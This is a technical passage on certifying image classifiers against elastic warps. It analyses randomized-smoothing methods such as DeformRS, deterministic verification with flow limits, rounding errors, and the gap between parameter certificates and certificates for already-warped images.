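Here i and j are the numbers of half-waves across and down the picture, the cᵢⱼ are the coefficients, and the w's are fixed weights. The vertical displacement has its own coefficients. With as many patterns as pixels, the sum can reproduce any field. Truncating the sum to a k by k window keeps only the patterns with i and j below k, so each component has k² coefficients, for a total of 2k². The remaining patterns vary slowly, so every field in the family is smooth, including the random ones used as noise.

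On a 32 by 32 image, a window size of k = 32 includes every pattern. If the weights also make the transform preserve lengths, Gaussian noise on the 2,048 coefficients is the same as Gaussian noise on the 2,048 displacement components, and the parametric DeformRS method becomes DeformRS-VF.

Alfarra and colleagues tested only k = 2, which has eight parameters. Each component of the displacement is then a mixture of four patterns:

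- a constant, which shifts the whole picture;
- one half-wave across the picture, which falls from 1 at the left edge through 0 in the middle to −1 at the right edge;
- one half-wave down the picture, which does the same from top to bottom;
- the product of the two half-waves, which is positive in two opposite corners and negative in the other two.

This allows only gentle bending. If the vertical displacement follows a half-wave across the picture, a straight horizontal line becomes a shallow S. If the horizontal displacement does, the middle of the picture is stretched or squeezed more than the sides. Along any row or column, each component of the displacement can rise or fall, but not both.

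Most of this bending is close to affine. Each component of an affine map combines three patterns: a constant, a straight ramp across and a straight ramp down. The best-fitting ramp accounts for 98.6% of the half-wave's squared size, so only the product pattern has no close affine counterpart. The cosine family has two more parameters than the affine family. The part of a random field that no affine map can reproduce makes up between an eighth and a quarter of the field's squared size, depending on the weights.

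The elastic warps that Simard and colleagues used for training would need a larger window. Their blur weakens the faster patterns by a known amount, so one can estimate how much of a typical warp each window captures. With a blur of 4 pixels on 29 by 29 digits, and treating the random field as mirrored at the edges, a window of k = 2 captures about 52% of the warp's squared size, k = 3 captures 82% and k = 4 captures 95%. A 4 by 4 window has 32 parameters, still far fewer than 2,048, but its random draws are already longer than the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. The k = 4 window would be a more informative test of the method on elastic warps than k = 2.

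At noise level 0.1, Alfarra and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.66% on MNIST and 66.45% on CIFAR-10 for changes to the coefficient vector of length up to 0.2. To reach that radius, the network must give the same label to at least 97.7% of the randomly warped copies. The average certified radius was 0.30 on MNIST and 0.24 on CIFAR-10, and the procedure could certify a radius of at most 0.38.

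The percentages come from the appendix table. The main text's 90% for MNIST roughly agrees with it, but the 80% for CIFAR-10 matches no row, and the highest CIFAR-10 value at this radius, at any noise level, is 69.47%. As with the general fields, the table is more reliable. By the table's figures, about a third of the photographs lack a correct answer certified to 0.2, even for this mild family.

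### What a radius of 0.2 means in pixels

Alfarra and colleagues admit that the certified set of cosine warps is hard to interpret, and they show sample images instead. The warped digits resemble other people's handwriting, and the authors describe the warped photographs as having ripples, although with k = 2 a ripple can be no more than a single bend. The samples give an idea of what certified warps look like, but not of where the guarantee stops. Anyone can check that a rotation of 8 degrees is within a certified limit of 10, but checking a cosine warp requires first working out its eight coefficients.

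That requires the weights w, which the appendix leaves unspecified, and the choice matters a great deal. One common convention sets them so that the transform preserves lengths. A coefficient change of 0.2 is then a field norm of 0.2 in units of half the picture's width, or 3.2 pixels on CIFAR-10. Spread over 1,024 pixels, this moves a typical pixel by a tenth of a pixel's width, too little to see. Another convention sets every weight to 1. A change of 0.2 in the constant pattern then moves every pixel by 3.2 pixel widths, which is 32 times as far.

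The results suggest that the weights were closer to the second convention. Under the first, noise of 0.1 would move a typical pixel by only about 0.14 steps. A network trained on such small warps should label nearly all copies of an image the same way, but a third of the CIFAR-10 images failed the test. The code that Alfarra and colleagues released should settle the question.

If the weights were all 1, the certificate covers substantial warps. A single half-wave could move pixels at the edges by 3.2 steps, with neighbouring vectors differing by at most 0.3 steps. All four patterns combined could move a corner by as much as 6.4 steps. That would be a useful guarantee on a 32-pixel photograph, and much stronger than any DeformRS-VF offers for warps of the whole picture, but readers should not have to infer a certificate's units from the accuracy figures.

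### Other bases for elastic warps

The corollary applies to any formula that turns a short list of numbers into a displacement field, not only to cosines. Researchers who align medical scans often use B-splines. They lay a coarse grid of control points over the image, give each point a displacement vector, and fill in the rest of the field smoothly. *SITReg* (2023), a neural network for aligning scans, works this way.

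B-splines would make a certificate easier to interpret. Each pixel's displacement is a weighted average of the vectors at nearby control points, so no pixel moves further than the largest control vector. A radius of 2 pixels would guarantee that the classifier's answer stays the same for every warp whose control vectors have a combined Euclidean length of up to 2 pixels. A 4 by 4 grid of control points has 32 parameters, as many as a cosine window of k = 4.

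A simple test can also rule out folding, where a warp doubles back on itself and scrambles the picture locally. *Hubless keypoint-based 3D deformable groupwise registration* (2018), following Rueckert and colleagues, uses the rule that a B-spline warp cannot fold if every control point moves by less than 0.4 of the grid spacing in each direction. With control points 8 pixels apart, the limit is 3.2 pixels. *SITReg* builds a similar limit into its network by capping the control values.

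Landmark splines, of which the thin-plate spline is the best known, start from chosen points such as the corners of the eyes. *Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features* (2017) describes how to set a displacement for each landmark, fix the displacement at zero along the boundary, interpolate a smooth field between them, and sample the image bilinearly. The parameters are again distances in pixels. *Neural Image Space Tessellation effect* (2026) notes that, for sparse control points in general, the choice of points limits the warps they can produce, although they are easier to interpret and more stable than a dense field. Attackers already use such parameters. The radar attack by Zhang and colleagues moves nine control points, so it searches over 18 numbers.

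No published certificate for image classifiers appears to use either kind of spline. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends deterministic verification to homographies, the changes that a flat scene undergoes when the camera moves. A homography has eight free parameters, as many as the cosine family at k = 2, but it keeps straight lines straight and so is not elastic. *Certified folding-free deformable image registration* (2026) deals with non-rigid warps but not with classifiers. Its certificate proves that a warp between two brain scans doesn't fold.

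Another option is to learn the parameters from examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a generator on CIFAR-10 photographs with 12 kinds of corruption, one of them elastic warping. The generator takes an original image and a list of latent numbers and produces a corrupted version. Smoothing then adds noise to the latent numbers. This method needs no formula for the warp, but the radius has no natural unit. The guarantee also covers only images that the generator can produce, which approximate real warps.

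Wong and Kolter found that different corruptions lie at different distances in the latent space, and that a limit of 5 excludes elastic warps. Their best certified accuracy was 39.4% at a radius of 3.9 and zero at 10.2, so none of their reported certificates covers elastic warps. The zero is not very informative, because 10.2 is about the largest radius that their 10,000 samples could certify at the strongest noise. They report no figures between those radii, where elastic warps begin.

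Niazi and colleagues take the realistic directions from the data. For each image, they find the 500 most similar training images, compute the main directions in which these vary, and shape the pixel noise to match. At σ = 0.5, their smile detector had a certified accuracy of 45% with equal noise on all pixels and 92% with the shaped noise. The comparison is not quite fair, because σ multiplies the local variation of the data for shaped noise but raw pixel values for equal noise, so the same σ does not mean the same amount of noise. The guarantee also covers only images that equal the original plus some mixture of those directions. A bent photograph will almost never be one of them, so the certificate offers little protection against elastic warps, even if the directions are realistic.

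## The case for bounding warped pixels under a smoothness limit

Both DeformRS methods certify a smoothed classifier by sampling. Ruoss and colleagues had already developed the first certificate for displacement fields of any shape, without sampling. Their proof applies to the ordinary network, which classifies the warped picture itself in a single pass, and it explicitly limits how rough the warp can be.

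The guarantee for an image is that its label cannot be changed by any displacement field with a maximum displacement of δ and a flow limit of γ, both measured in grid steps. Because δ limits each pixel separately, every pixel may move by the full δ at once. In most of the experiments, δ limits each component of a displacement vector instead of its length, so a pixel can move diagonally by up to 1.41δ.

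### The exact range of one pixel

With a limit of δ on each component, a pixel's sampling point can land anywhere in a square with sides of 2δ, centred on the pixel. The grid lines cut this square into pieces, each inside one interpolation cell (the area between four neighbouring pixels). Within a cell, bilinear interpolation has the form

value at (v, w) = A + Bv + Cw + Dvw,

where (v, w) is the landing point and A, B, C and D depend on the four corner pixels. If v stays fixed, the value changes linearly with w. From any point inside a piece, one of the two directions along w therefore never lowers the value, and following it leads to the boundary. The highest value must occur there, and by the same argument so must the lowest.

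The boundary of each piece consists of horizontal and vertical segments. The value is linear along each segment, so its largest and smallest values on the boundary occur at segment ends. For δ up to 1, an interior pixel has nine such points: the pixel itself, the four corners of the square and the midpoints of its sides. The largest and smallest of the nine interpolated values are the exact bounds.

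If δ limits the Euclidean length, the square becomes a disc. The value can peak partway along an arc, and finding that peak requires solving a quartic equation. Ruoss and colleagues avoid gradient descent and similar searches here, because a search that missed the true maximum would make the bound false.

Together, the ranges form a box that contains every warped version of the image. For a greyscale image the box is exact, meaning that every image in it is a warp of the original, because each pixel moves independently and can take any value in its range.

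Two displacement components determine all three colour values of a pixel, so the colours a warp can produce form only a surface inside the pixel's three-dimensional box. Ruoss and colleagues sampled 10,000 fields at δ = 1, found that the sampled ranges covered about 99% of the box, and concluded that the bounds are reasonably tight. But their test compares ranges one channel at a time, and those ranges are exact anyway, so it can't detect that the box also contains combinations of channel values that no warp produces.

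### Linking neighbouring pixels

The box also does not account for smoothness. It allows one pixel to take its highest value while its neighbour takes its lowest, even if the two would have to move in opposite directions. The flow limit rules this out, but it applies to displacements, while a verifier (a program that proves properties of networks) works with pixel values.

Ruoss and colleagues connect the two with planes. For each pixel they find a lower and an upper bound that are linear in its displacement (vₓ, v_y):

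λ₀ + λ₁vₓ + λ₂v_y ≤ pixel value ≤ υ₀ + υ₁vₓ + υ₂v_y.

The lower plane is the solution to a small linear program that minimises the total gap between the plane and the pixel values at the candidate points, while keeping the plane at or below all of them. Checking these points is enough because subtracting a plane from A + Bv + Cw + Dvw leaves an expression of the same form, whose minimum again lies at a candidate point. The upper plane works the same way.

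Earlier verifiers used such planes for rotations. There a single angle moves the whole picture, so the planes automatically tie the pixels together. In a free displacement field every pixel has its own two components, and the planes alone tie nothing. The flow limit supplies the link. For every pair of neighbours i and j it adds

−γ ≤ vₓ(i) − vₓ(j) ≤ γ,

and the same for v_y.

### From pixels to the label

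The last step is to show that the network scores the correct label above every other label for all pixel values that satisfy these constraints. Ruoss and colleagues do this with two main verifiers, both for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

DeepPoly, the faster verifier, gives every unit a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the units before it. To bound the margin between two scores, it substitutes these bounds backwards, layer by layer, until only a weighted sum of pixel values remains. If the box is the only constraint, the worst case puts each pixel at one end of its range. Finding the worst case under the planes and the flow limit as well requires solving another linear program.

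The other verifier solves a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A zero-or-one unknown records whether a ReLU unit is on or off. This describes the network exactly, but solving the program can take a very long time. The verifier adds the planes and flow limits as constraints.

For greyscale images without a flow limit, both the box and the mixed-integer program are exact, so if the solver finishes without a proof, some allowed field changes the label. Ruoss and colleagues show a digit for which their attack found no such field at δ = 0.3, although the exact verifier implies that one exists. With a flow limit, the planes don't bound the pixel values exactly, so a failed proof doesn't show whether such a field exists.

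### A network with two pixels

Ruoss and colleagues illustrate the steps with a tiny network that has two input pixels, x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5. With δ = 0.5, the pixel ranges are [0, 0.25] for x₀ and [0.25, 0.75] for x₁. The flow limit is γ = 0.25. The network computes

- x₂ = 2x₀ − x₁ + 0.25 and x₃ = x₁ − x₀ + 0.125;
- x₄ = ReLU(x₂) and x₅ = ReLU(x₃);
- the scores x₆ = −2x₄ and x₇ = −x₄ + x₅.

On the unwarped image, the scores x₆ and x₇ are 0 and 0.625, so the classifier picks the label scored by x₇. The proof must show that x₇ − x₆, which equals x₄ + x₅, stays positive.

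Carrying the ranges through the network one layer at a time puts x₆ between −1 and 0 and x₇ between −0.375 and 0.875. These ranges overlap because the method treats x₄ as if it could be large in one score and small in the other, so the proof fails. Back-substitution avoids this. Since x₄ ≥ 0 and x₅ ≥ x₃, the margin is at least x₁ − x₀ + 0.125, and the pixel ranges make that at least 0.125, so the proof succeeds without using smoothness.

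Changing the constant in x₃ from 0.125 to −0.125 makes the task harder. The same reasoning now gives a margin of at least 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.125 = −0.125, which is not enough. Let vₓ and wₓ be the horizontal displacements of the two pixels. The planes are x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25vₓ and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5wₓ, and putting them into the margin gives

x₇ − x₆ ≥ 0.25 + 0.5wₓ − 0.25vₓ.

If the displacements can take any values between −0.5 and 0.5, the worst case is wₓ = −0.5 and vₓ = 0.5, and the bound is −0.125 again. But these displacements differ by 1, four times the flow limit. To use the limit, we can rewrite the right-hand side as 0.25 + 0.25wₓ + 0.25(wₓ − vₓ). The second term is at least −0.125, and the flow limit keeps the third at or above −0.0625, so the margin is at least 0.0625 and the proof succeeds.

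| Method, for the harder network | Proven lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Ranges carried forward layer by layer | −0.5 |
| Back-substitution with pixel ranges | −0.125 |
| Back-substitution with planes | −0.125 |
| Planes and flow limit | 0.0625 |
| Exact minimum over the two pixel ranges | 0.125 |

The last row, which follows from the network's formulas, shows that even rough fields cannot change this network's label. A mixed-integer program would have proved this from the pixel ranges alone. In this example the flow limit makes up for the looseness of DeepPoly's bounds, and something similar happens in the experiments.

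### Results on digits and photographs

Ruoss and colleagues tested 100 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the certification rates at δ = 0.4 for a small convolutional network on each dataset. They trained the MNIST network on adversarial warps with δ = 0.5. The CIFAR-10 network was trained for provable robustness to changes in pixel values of up to 8/255, rather than to warps.

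| Flow limit γ | MNIST, DeepPoly | MNIST, mixed-integer | CIFAR-10, DeepPoly | CIFAR-10, mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 89% | 31% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 91% | 32% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 75% | 98% | 35% | 67% |
| 0.001 | 77% | 99% | 37% | 69% |

The rise from 6% to 77% on MNIST is the most striking result, but it reflects DeepPoly's imprecision more than the effect of requiring smooth warps. The mixed-integer program certified 89% of the digits against both smooth and rough fields, so most of the images that DeepPoly failed on were already robust without the smoothness limit. The limit is still useful there because DeepPoly took 12 seconds per digit at γ = 0.001, while the mixed-integer program took 43. On CIFAR-10, the certified rate rises from 38% to 69% even with the stronger verifier, which is better evidence that the smoothness limit itself matters.

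The solver had five minutes per image and appears to have run out of time in some cases. At δ = 0.3, the mixed-integer rate on the same MNIST network drops from 99% to 98% as γ tightens from 0.01 to 0.001. A tighter limit allows fewer warps, so with unlimited time the solver should certify every image that it certified under the looser one.

The largest network was a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 108,000 units, for which the solver had ten minutes. At δ = 0.4 the results were:

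| Verifier | Certified, no flow limit | Certified, γ = 0.1 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 72% | 76% | 77 s, rising to 394 s |
| Mixed-integer program | 87% | 89% | 446 s, rising to 1,168 s |

Here the flow limit added between two and four percentage points and multiplied the running time by 2.6 to 5.

### What the percentages are shares of

These rates are probably shares of the correctly classified images, because the method is part of ETH Zurich's *ERAN*, a verification tool that skips misclassified images and reports robust images that way. The rates of 69% and 89% cannot be certified accuracies, which are the share of all test images that are both correctly classified and certified, because the small CIFAR-10 network classifies only 42.60% of the test images correctly and the residual network only 27.70%.

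The arithmetic doesn't quite fit a random sample of 100 images, though, because the small network would get only about 43 of them right. Its mixed-integer rates include 69%, 70% and 71%, which are so close together that the denominator must be at least 67. Ruoss and colleagues may have drawn 100 images from the correctly classified ones, or they may have counted every image whose label provably stays the same, right or wrong. In the first case, the certified accuracy is about 29% for the small network at γ = 0.001 and about 25% for the residual network at γ = 0.1. In the second case, 43% and 28% are only upper limits on those accuracies. The difference hardly matters on MNIST, because the network in the table is 97.53% accurate.

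### How much warping the limits allow

All the rates above are for displacements of less than a pixel. They fall quickly as δ grows, even for a network trained to be provably robust. With δ limiting the Euclidean length of each displacement and no flow limit, the mixed-integer program certified 95% of digits at δ = 0.3, 74% at 0.5, 33% at 0.7 and 13% at 0.9. ADef's warps of MNIST digits typically move at least one pixel further than any of these limits allows. Its warps of ImageNet photographs are smaller, but Ruoss and colleagues did not certify any ImageNet network.

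The tightest flow limits also leave almost no elastic warp to certify. Opposite corners of a 28 by 28 digit image are 54 grid steps apart, so at γ = 0.001 any two displacement vectors differ by at most 0.054 in each component, and the field is nearly a rigid shift.

The ban on sampling outside the picture removes most of the shift. Pixels on the left and right edges cannot sample further outward. The edges are 27 steps apart, so under the smoothness limit no pixel in the row can move sideways by more than 0.027 steps. The same holds vertically. At γ = 0.01 the cap is 0.27, still below the nominal δ of 0.4.

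Taken literally, the rates of 77% and 69% are for warps that move pixels by about three hundredths of a step, which hardly bends the picture. The proofs may cover more, because the published linear program contains the planes and flow limits but not the rule about the edges. Away from the border, it may also cover shifts of up to 0.4 steps, but these are nearly rigid and hardly bend the picture either.

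The results at γ = 0.1 are more relevant to elastic warps. At that limit, a displacement component can go from −0.4 to 0.4 within eight pixels, which bends the image, though faintly. The mixed-integer program certified 91% of the digits and 46% of the photographs at this limit. The warps Simard and colleagues used for training are larger and more than twice as rough.

Ruoss and colleagues advise against using their method if the only threat is rotation, and recommend verifiers built for rotation instead. They argue that even a small rotation moves pixels a long way if they are far from the centre, and that a rotation needs a large γ because it has a singularity at its centre. The claim about a singularity appears to be mistaken, because a rotation's displacement field is linear in the coordinates, so neighbouring vectors differ by the same amount everywhere. For 10 degrees that difference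 is about 0.17 per component, which is still more than the flow limits they tested. They also suggest feeding their pixel ranges into a rotation verifier, which would cover a warp followed by a rotation.

### Rounding errors

A proof about the ordinary network still assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round every result. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write that the resulting discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that neural network verifiers produce. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) makes the same point and cites an algorithm that searches for inputs on which rounding makes a certified network fail.

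ERAN accounts for rounding errors, except in the solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. The flow limit depends on linear programs, so this exception affects every result that uses smoothness. Of the four MNIST rates for DeepPoly in the table, only the 6% is clearly unaffected. Rounding is unlikely to invalidate a proof with a wide margin, but Ruoss and colleagues report only whether each proof succeeded, not its margin.

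### Cost and later work

Computing the bounds takes little time compared with verifying the network. The pixel ranges take at most 0.02 seconds per image, even on ImageNet. The planes take an average of 1.63 seconds on MNIST, 5.03 on CIFAR-10 and 236 on ImageNet. Ruoss and colleagues expect that parallel computation would reduce the ImageNet time. They argue that only better training is still needed for ImageNet certificates, since no networks at that scale were both accurate and provably robust.

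Progress since then has been mainly in training and verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a CIFAR-10 network trained for provable robustness to pixel changes of up to 8/255, the same limit as for the small network above. Its accuracy is 57.19%, compared with 42.60% for the older network. For changes of up to 2/255, a similar network has an accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. Such networks could give much better warp certificates, although robustness to pixel changes doesn't guarantee robustness to warps.

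The linear programs for the flow limit could also become faster to solve. A 32 by 32 image has 1,984 pairs of neighbours, and limiting two components from above and below for each pair makes 7,936 inequalities. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) handles linear constraints on a graphics card by adjusting the weight of one constraint at a time. It took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a standard solver stopped after ten iterations, and the bounds were about as accurate. The constraints it uses mostly arise while the verifier splits a problem into cases, but the method also accepts constraints from other sources. The speed-up might be smaller for the flow limit, because the method would have to go through thousands of constraints in turn.

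Until recently there was also no standard way to give such a problem to a competing verifier. The competition's old file format could not express such linear constraints, but Ladner and colleagues report that its 2026 replacement can. Their benchmarks include digits sheared by a learned generator and indoor scenes seen from a slightly moved camera, but apparently no free displacement fields. For camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, the indoor benchmark gives each pixel a lower and an upper bound, much like the first step of Ruoss and colleagues' method.

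No one appears to have extended the method in 2025 or 2026. Work on deterministic verification of geometric changes has instead concentrated on warps with few parameters. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) tightens the pixel bounds for transformations such as rotation, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* extends that approach to changes of perspective. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) lets each object in a scene move separately. The 2021 results are therefore still the only deterministic certificates for free displacement fields, and they come from small networks whose accuracy on photographs was low even for 2021.

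## Does the certificate cover an image that arrives already warped?

Both DeformRS guarantees assume that the smoothed classifier still has the original image. But most attackers cannot change what happens inside a classifier. They submit an image that is already warped, and the smoothed classifier warps it again with its own random noise.

A parameter certificate guarantees a stable prediction when the warp parameters change inside a classifier that still has the original image, whereas an image certificate covers an image that was warped before the classifier received it. The two guarantees differ only when the smoothing noise is itself a warp. They are the same for pixel noise, including the shaped noise of Niazi and colleagues, because an added pattern δ and the noise ε sum to x + δ + ε. They are also the same for an ordinary network, such as those that Ruoss and colleagues certify, because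 it adds no warp of its own.

### The case for a parameter certificate

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that their guarantee is "a more relaxed version of certification" than a proof that warped inputs receive similar predictions. They argue that it still matters where attackers control the parameters of a simulator or a generative model.

A parameter certificate is enough for some systems. Suppose a program renders a face from a three-dimensional model and an attacker may choose the pose. The program adds random noise to the attacker's pose, renders the face 100,000 times and classifies the renderings. The certificate applies because the pose and the noise are added together before rendering. If the attacker renders the face and submits only the finished image, the program can no longer add noise to the pose before rendering, so the certificate doesn't apply.

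The certificate also doesn't apply to one of Alfarra and colleagues' motivating examples, protecting self-driving cars against accidental camera movements. Once the camera has moved, the classifier receives an image that has already changed and has no unmoved original to sample from.

Their comparisons with other work should be read with the same care. They say their setting matches that of an earlier deterministic verifier, but that verifier handles ordinary networks, for which a parameter certificate is automatically an image certificate. They do warn that several other methods in their tables assume a different kind of attacker and are not directly comparable.

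### The case for an image certificate

One of those methods aims at the image certificate directly. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, write φ(x, α) for the image x transformed with parameter α, and look for the set of α for which the smoothed classifier g satisfies

g(φ(x, α)) = g(x).

To classify the arriving image φ(x, α), g transforms it again with random ε, so the base classifier sees φ(φ(x, α), ε). The proof needs to relate this double transformation to a single one. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if it allows this, meaning that for every α there is a function γ_α with

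φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β)) for every image x and every β.

The function γ_α must also be smooth and reversible. If γ_α(β) is simply α + β, the transformation is additive.

Gaussian blur is additive when its parameter is the squared width. For example, blurring with parameter 4 and then with parameter 5 is the same as blurring once with parameter 9. Changing brightness and contrast together is resolvable but not additive, because the second contrast change also scales the first brightness shift.

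For a resolvable transformation, the already transformed image produces the same noisy copies as the original would if the noise were γ_α(ε) instead of ε. The proof then compares the two noise distributions for the worst possible base classifier, as in the proof for pixel noise. When γ_α only shifts a Gaussian distribution, this gives the radius that DeformRS uses. So for additive transformations, a parameter certificate and an image certificate have the same radius.

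### The composition gap

None of these papers calculates how far apart the two guarantees are for a general displacement field, or works through the examples below, but the calculation is short. Let ψ be the attacker's field and ε(p) the noise at pixel p. The arriving image has the value x(q + ψ(q)) at any point q. The smoothed classifier samples it at q = p + ε(p), so it reads the original at

p + ε(p) + ψ(p + ε(p)).

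The parameter certificate assumes that it reads the original at

p + ε(p) + ψ(p).

The difference is ψ(p + ε(p)) − ψ(p). Its length is at most |ε(p)| times the Lipschitz constant of ψ, the fastest rate at which the displacement changes across the picture.

A ripple that moves each pixel in row m sideways by 2 sin(2πm/32) pixels makes vertical lines wavy, with an amplitude of 2 pixels and a period of 32 rows. The displacement changes by at most 2 × 2π/32 = 0.39 pixels per row. At the lowest noise level on CIFAR-10, the vertical noise has a standard deviation of 1.6 pixels, so a noisy sampling point typically lands about 1.6 rows above or below the original point. At that distance, the ripple's displacement differs from its value at the original point by up to 0.63 pixels.

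The DeformRS theorem covers a displacement that the attacker fixes before the classifier draws its noise. The gap amounts to a small extra displacement that changes with every draw, so it can't simply be subtracted from the certified radius.

When the noise comes from the same family as the attack, the gap depends on how members of the family combine:

| Family | Attack and noise | Composition gap at p |
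|---|---|---|
| Shifts | a, then e | none |
| Rotations about the centre | α, then ε | none, because the angles add |
| Scalings | factor α, then 1 + ε | (α − 1)εp |
| Affine maps | Ap + a, then Ep + e | AEp + Ae |
| Cosine fields | coefficients c, then ε | a field that is usually outside the family |

(All of these leave out resampling errors and the edges of the picture.)

For scalings with uniform noise, the gap does not weaken the guarantee. Suppose the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, so the factors run from 0.5 to 1.5 without an attack. If the attacker scales by 0.9, the parameter certificate assumes that the combined factors run from 0.4 to 1.4, but they actually run from 0.45 to 1.35. In the worst case, the top label loses the factors from 1.35 to 1.5 and a rival gains those from 0.45 to 0.5. These stretches total 0.20 out of a range of length 1, so the answer is safe if the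 top label leads by more than 0.20 in probability, the same lead that the parameter certificate requires.

### When the noise absorbs the gap

Differences in individual noise samples also do no harm if the noise distribution keeps its shape. For example, an affine attack with matrix A and shift a turns the noise (E, e) into ((I + A)E, (I + A)e), where I is the identity matrix, and then adds (A, a). If the attack is a rotation, I + A only rotates the noise, which leaves a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions unchanged. The affine certificate of DeformRS-Par therefore carries over in full to rotated and shifted images, apart from resampling.

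The DeformRS certificate for affine warps doesn't cover an image that arrives already zoomed, though the certificate for scalings alone does. An attack with a scale factor of 1.2 makes all six noise entries 20% larger, and this change in spread alone could move a label's probability by as much as 0.24. The affine family is resolvable, so one can calculate a valid image certificate for it, but the radius from DeformRS is too large.

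DeformRS-VF adds noise to every coordinate, which closes more of the gap than one might expect. In the ripple example, once the classifier has drawn the vertical noise, every sampling point has a definite height, so the ripple moves it sideways by a definite amount. The sideways noise is independent of the vertical noise, and the ordinary Gaussian argument applies to it. Averaging over the vertical noise doesn't weaken the bound, because the worst-case probability is a convex function of the original one.

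For an image of N pixels and a ripple of amplitude a, the total sideways displacement has a field norm of at most a√N, whatever the vertical noise. The answer for the arriving image is therefore safe if a√N is below the certified radius. At the average CIFAR-10 radius of 3.73 pixels, this covers amplitudes up to 0.12 pixels, compared with 0.16 pixels for the parameter certificate.

Other smooth fields also slightly stretch the noise cloud around each pixel. A small sine warp that squeezes and stretches the columns, with the same period of 32 pixels, shortens the usable radius by roughly 5% at a noise level of 1.6 pixels. At 8 pixels, the highest level that Alfarra and colleagues plot, the required radius nearly doubles. So the composition gap is a minor weakness of DeformRS-VF at low noise. The small size of its certificates for warps of the whole picture is a much greater limitation.

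The gap is a bigger problem for the cosine family, whose certified warps may be large enough to see. With a window of k = 2, the family contains the half-wave cos(πs), where s runs from 0 to 1 across the picture. Suppose an attacker applies this half-wave and the noise then shifts the picture sideways by a distance d, as a fraction of its width. The half-wave becomes

cos(π(s + d)) = cos(πs) cos(πd) − sin(πs) sin(πd).

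The last term contains sin(πs), which is zero at both edges and highest in the middle. No combination of the family's four patterns can produce it. Even the simplest noise therefore moves the warp outside the family, and no function γ_α can map it back. If the cosine weights were all 1, a certified coefficient of 0.2 would be an amplitude of 3.2 pixels on CIFAR-10. A noise shift of 1.6 pixels would then leave a gap of 0.5 pixels in the middle of the image.

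A larger window does not help with this, because shifting a cosine always produces a sine of the same frequency, and composing two cosine fields also creates higher frequencies.

### Resampling twice

An image that arrives already warped has been interpolated once, and the smoothed classifier interpolates it again. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, identified this as the main obstacle to an image certificate. Because of interpolation and rounding, image transformations do not compose, even when the underlying geometric transformations do. Li and colleagues show that rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees.

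A shift shows the size of the effect. Suppose a 32 by 32 picture is black on the left half and white on the right. Moving it by one pixel keeps the edge sharp, but moving it by half a pixel twice gives two grey columns at the edge, each off by a quarter of the range from black to white. The l2 distance between the two results is 2.0. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.9, so it couldn't cover this error, even though shifts have no composition gap.

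A warp can erase fine detail. If an image consists of alternating black and white columns one pixel wide, shifting it by half a pixel turns it uniformly grey. Many noisy copies of the original still contain stripes, so a classifier given the original may get a large parameter certificate, but every noisy copy of the shifted image is grey.

Warps also push parts of the picture out of the frame. Li and colleagues treat shifts as additive if they are rounded to whole pixels and reflection fills the uncovered strip. Rounding removes the interpolation error, but reflection doesn't appear to be enough. If a row with values 1, 2, 3, 4 moves right by one pixel, reflection gives 1, 1, 2, 3. Moving it back gives 1, 2, 3, 3, so the 4 is lost. Shifts add exactly if the picture wraps around at its edges or has a wide enough plain border, as many images of handwritten digits do.

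### Point clouds

Point clouds avoid the composition gap for general displacements. Pérez and colleagues note that most point-cloud networks take only the points' coordinates as input, and conclude that parameter certification is equivalent to input certification. If an attacker moves point i from pᵢ to pᵢ + ψᵢ, the classifier adds noise εᵢ to get pᵢ + ψᵢ + εᵢ, as the theorem assumes. Each displacement stays with its point, whereas in an image the noise changes where the classifier reads the attacker's displacement field. Point clouds also have no resampling error.

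The equivalence does not extend to every family with a few parameters. In *TPC*, Chu, Li and Li (2022) sort such families by how they compose. Rotations about a fixed axis are additive, and so are twists, which rotate each point about the vertical axis by an angle proportional to its height z. A twist doesn't change any point's height, so the angles of successive twists add. Rotations about arbitrary axes are composable but not additive, because their order matters.

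Tapering is not even composable. It multiplies a point's horizontal coordinates by 1 + θz, so an attack with θ followed by noise η multiplies them by

(1 + θz)(1 + ηz) = 1 + (θ + η)z + θηz².

Applying two tapers in a row multiplies their scaling factors, which produces a z² term that no single taper has. With θ and η both at 0.2, the combined factor at height 1 is 1.44, whereas adding the parameters, as a parameter certificate does, gives 1.40. Pérez and colleagues certify tapering too, so their claim of equivalence is too broad for that transformation.

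Chu and colleagues instead certify tapering with independent noise on all the coordinates. They taper the cloud by M + 1 evenly spaced amounts between −R and R and certify a small ball around each result. If every ball has a radius of at least R√N/(2M), where N is the number of points, the balls together cover all the tapers in between. With 1,024 points, R = 0.2 and 41 tapers, each ball needs a radius of at least 0.08, close to the average radii that Pérez and colleagues found for such noise.

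### Methods for transformations that do not compose

Li and colleagues had used the same idea for rotating and scaling images. Their classifier adds noise to pixel values, and changes to pixel values combine by addition, so it never has to combine two warps. They rotate the image by many angles in the range, certify a ball of pixel changes around each rotated image, and prove that every rotation in between lies inside one of the balls. In one CIFAR-10 example, they use 556 angles.

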